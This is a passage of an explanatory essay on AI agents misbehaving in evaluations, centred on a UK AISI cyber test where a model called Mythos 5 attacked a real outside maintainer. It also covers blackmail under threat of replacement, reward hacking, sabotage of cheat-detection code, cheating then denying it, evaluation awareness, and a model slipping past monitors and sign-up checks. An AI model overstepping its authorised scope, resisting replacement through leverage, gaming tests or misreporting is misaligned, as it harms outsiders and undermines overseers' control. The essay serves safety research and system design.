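When a long task fills the context window, the software has the model write a summary and continue from it. Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, then let the model continue from the edited version for up to 50 turns. A separate program with no internet access simulated the tools' responses.

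The original summary called the people involved "personas", so the researchers first replaced that with "people". They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and that the maintainer was not among the authorised targets. Another was that no computer in the test network used the project's software, so the attack couldn't lead to the data the agent was looking for. In a further version, they added a section headed with an order not to attack.

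Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same run. Anthropic's researchers replayed it from several points, and in some replays they edited the model's earlier reasoning. The table combines UK AISI's results with the figures Bot Mutiny reports from Anthropic's replays.

| Replays by | Starting point | Change to the input | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|---|
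| UK AISI | About to submit the code | 16 clarifications | Continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs |
| UK AISI | About to submit the code | 16 clarifications and an order not to attack | Continued in 3 of 25 |
| Anthropic | Before the attack | None | Began it in 83% |
| Anthropic | Before the attack | Earlier reasoning edited to note possible harm to real people | Began it in 13% |
| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | None | Stopped in 2% |
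| Anthropic | Middle or late in the attack | Edited to show that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person made no visible difference once the attack had started. A result of 25 out of 25 is consistent with a true rate as low as 89 per cent, so the clarifications may have had a small effect that the test missed. UK AISI also counted preparing an attack as continuing it.

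The direct order worked much better than the facts, but it still failed three times in 25, which is a lot for such a plain instruction. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that these orders usually come from the system prompt or the user, and a model might give them more weight when they do.

Anthropic's early replays suggest that a warning can work if it comes before the attack. Anthropic suspects that a model that has started on a course of action tends to continue, a kind of "momentum". This would explain why Anthropic's early edits worked and UK AISI's clarifications didn't, but the two teams also edited different things. Anthropic's successful edit changed the model's own reasoning, which menus and length limits on the user's typing don't control.

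### The right answer and the wrong action

UK AISI also gave Mythos 5 the edited summaries and, instead of letting it resume the task, asked whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was out of scope. When the summary included about four clarifications, the model answered correctly more often than not. It still attacked when given the same summary and told to continue its work.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

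A developer who checks the response premise by asking a model what it considers harmful could therefore approve a model that does those things during a long task, so the test has to involve giving the model actual tasks.

When Mythos 5 gave a wrong answer about the maintainer, it usually gave bad reasons too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, the model cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 34 per cent, it argued that the exercise must be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

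The model also gave that answer more often as the attack went on, and new information doesn't seem to explain the change. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 assess what the agent had seen during 25 of the replays. In 18 of them, it judged that the evidence was against any link between the maintainer and the test, and in one, that the evidence favoured a link.

The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training has rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, giving the model better information will only partly solve the problem.

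An analysis Anthropic published in September points to the same conclusion. It covers four other incidents in which evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a misconfiguration had in fact connected it to the real internet. The false statement made Claude's behaviour much more excusable than Mythos 5's in UK AISI's test. But Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when the researchers edited the input to make it clearer that it was not in a simulation.

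A model's bad reasoning can also mislead software that monitors for harmful behaviour. In one of the September incidents, an Anthropic monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the attack, because the model described its actions as harmless in its reasoning. However, Anthropic says the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged the fake-account run immediately.

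### Eight models on 100 challenges

To test whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated challenges, each with instructions that named a permitted target, and ran eight models on them. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not go through with an attack.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
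|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
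| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had rates of zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly declined because an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into difficulties or expected to. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might overcome those difficulties, and the researchers think this may partly explain the higher rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

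Two of the other figures are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often with more context.

Newer Claude models did better in Anthropic's replays of the original run. Bot Mutiny reports that these models, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, started the attack at most 13 per cent of the time. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better safety training may have helped, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. The newer models raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of its runs.

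If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, then any clue that distinguishes a test from real work acts like the year in the backdoor experiments, except that nobody planted the behaviour. The clues may be things a designer can't eliminate by removing a field, such as how tidy the files are or how quickly a simulated colleague replies.

Models' awareness of being tested seems to be a growing problem. Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal workings and found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says almost nothing about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

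### Blackmail in an invented company

A year before the UK AISI incident, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models would act against a company that deployed them. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), they had 16 models from several developers handle email at a fictional company. The system prompt gave each model a goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model then read emails showing that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace the model with another system that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. None of the emails suggested blackmail, but the model could send messages without anyone's approval.

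Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Some models did so when threatened with replacement even if the company's plans didn't conflict with their stated goal. In a second scenario, a conflict over goals, even without a threat, was enough to make models leak company secrets. When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed the executive. Instructions forbidding such behaviour made it less frequent but didn't eliminate it.

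In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it concluded that it was being tested. In UK AISI's incident, by contrast, the model used the idea that its target was simulated as a reason to go ahead. A model may see attacking a simulated person as part of the job when it thinks the test is of its skill, but not when it thinks the test is of its conduct.

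Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers had placed the secret and the threat side by side in a small set of emails and had closed off most of the gentler ways to respond. A model trained on fiction might just continue the story as fiction usually would. Lynch and colleagues accepted much of this, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The 96 per cent rate came from a scenario built to provoke blackmail, so it is a poor guide to how often an office assistant would attempt it.

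Anthropic's 2026 follow-up cites a case from outside the laboratory, which weakens the objection that nothing like this happens there. A maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Nobody had arranged for Mythos 5 to find its target in UK AISI's test either.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, however, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage research and found no confirmed case. The models couldn't reliably tell the test scenarios from real use.

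### Where such tendencies come from

Developers might give a model a harmful tendency by accident. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described one way this could happen in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the answer contains an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers recommended harmful acts or argued that AI should enslave people.

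On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of the answers were bad in this way, compared with none from the original model. The result depended on what the training examples implied about the user. When the researchers kept the flawed code but had the user request it for a computer security class, the broad change didn't appear. One explanation is that the model had learned something like a willingness to harm its users, which then affected its behaviour on other tasks.

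Eight questions would fit on the bank's menu, so a three-bit input was enough to bring out the behaviour. The menu would also make the behaviour easy to detect. If each question produced a bad answer 20 per cent of the time, a person who read one answer to each would see at least one bad answer about 83 per cent of the time. With free text, a reviewer might never think to ask the right questions.

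Training on graded tasks can have a similar effect. A developer gives the model a programming problem and rewards it if its code passes the tests. The model may find that it can pass without solving the problem by making the test program stop early and report success. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic first gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real tasks where the tricks worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to those tasks. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of runs.

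They found that if the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. As with the security class, changing what the behaviour meant changed what the model learned from it.

Cheating is still common. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested five leading models on cyber tasks in July 2026 and that all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked.

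### Limiting the input and limiting the tools

A model that only picks from a menu has little opportunity to behave as Mythos 5 did. It answers once and stops, so it doesn't meet a series of obstacles or build on its own earlier mistakes, and it can't write to a maintainer. But these benefits come from the short task and the lack of tools, and a designer can restrict task length and tools separately from the input channel.

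Suppose a chain of shops uses a model to buy packaging. In one design, the manager clicks on one of four tasks, such as "cut packaging costs by 10 per cent", so the manager's input carries two bits. The model can then send email, browse the web and pay with the company's card. In the other design, the model reads every email from the chain's two suppliers in full, but it can only answer "A", "B" or "no order". Once a week, ordinary software reads the answer and places a standard order of at most £500.

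| | Four-item menu, many tools | Full emails, three possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the manager or suppliers can send | 2 bits, plus whatever the tools bring in | Text of any length |
| A harmful act the model could think of itself | Threatening a supplier with false reviews | Choosing the worse supplier every week |
| Who could steer the model | Anyone whose email or web page it reads | Either supplier |
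| Most it can spend in a year | Up to the card's limit | £26,000 |

The first design accepts a narrower range of inputs but allows far more harm. If the agent can't find a cheaper supplier honestly, it may try dishonest means, even if nobody suggests them.

The limit of £26,000 in the second design holds even if a supplier takes complete control of the model, or if training has given the model a tendency to waste money. The limit is 52 orders of £500, so the manager can calculate it without knowing anything about the model. However, it covers only what the software can do with the answer. If the packaging is for food and one supplier's boxes are unsafe, a wrong choice could cost much more than £500.

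Narrowing the input is still useful in the second design. The manager could give the model only each supplier's price and delivery time, as numbers, instead of the emails, which would stop a supplier from talking the model into a bad choice. A supplier could still lie about the price, and the model could still choose badly from accurate figures, but the loss would stay within the same limit.

In UK AISI's test, cutting off the internet would have protected the maintainer without any change to the instructions. The institute now wants evaluators to justify internet access each time and argues that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic says the institute has committed to running these tests offline until it has stronger controls. Offline tests are somewhat less realistic, since a human attacker would have the internet, and the isolation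 works only if the sandbox has no flaws.

Software has to enforce such a limit. GitHub's sign-up checks hindered the agents in UK AISI's test, but Mythos 5 got past them. The £500 cap is different because the model's answer cannot change it. If someone let the model propose new suppliers or choose the order size, the manager would have to work out the limit again.
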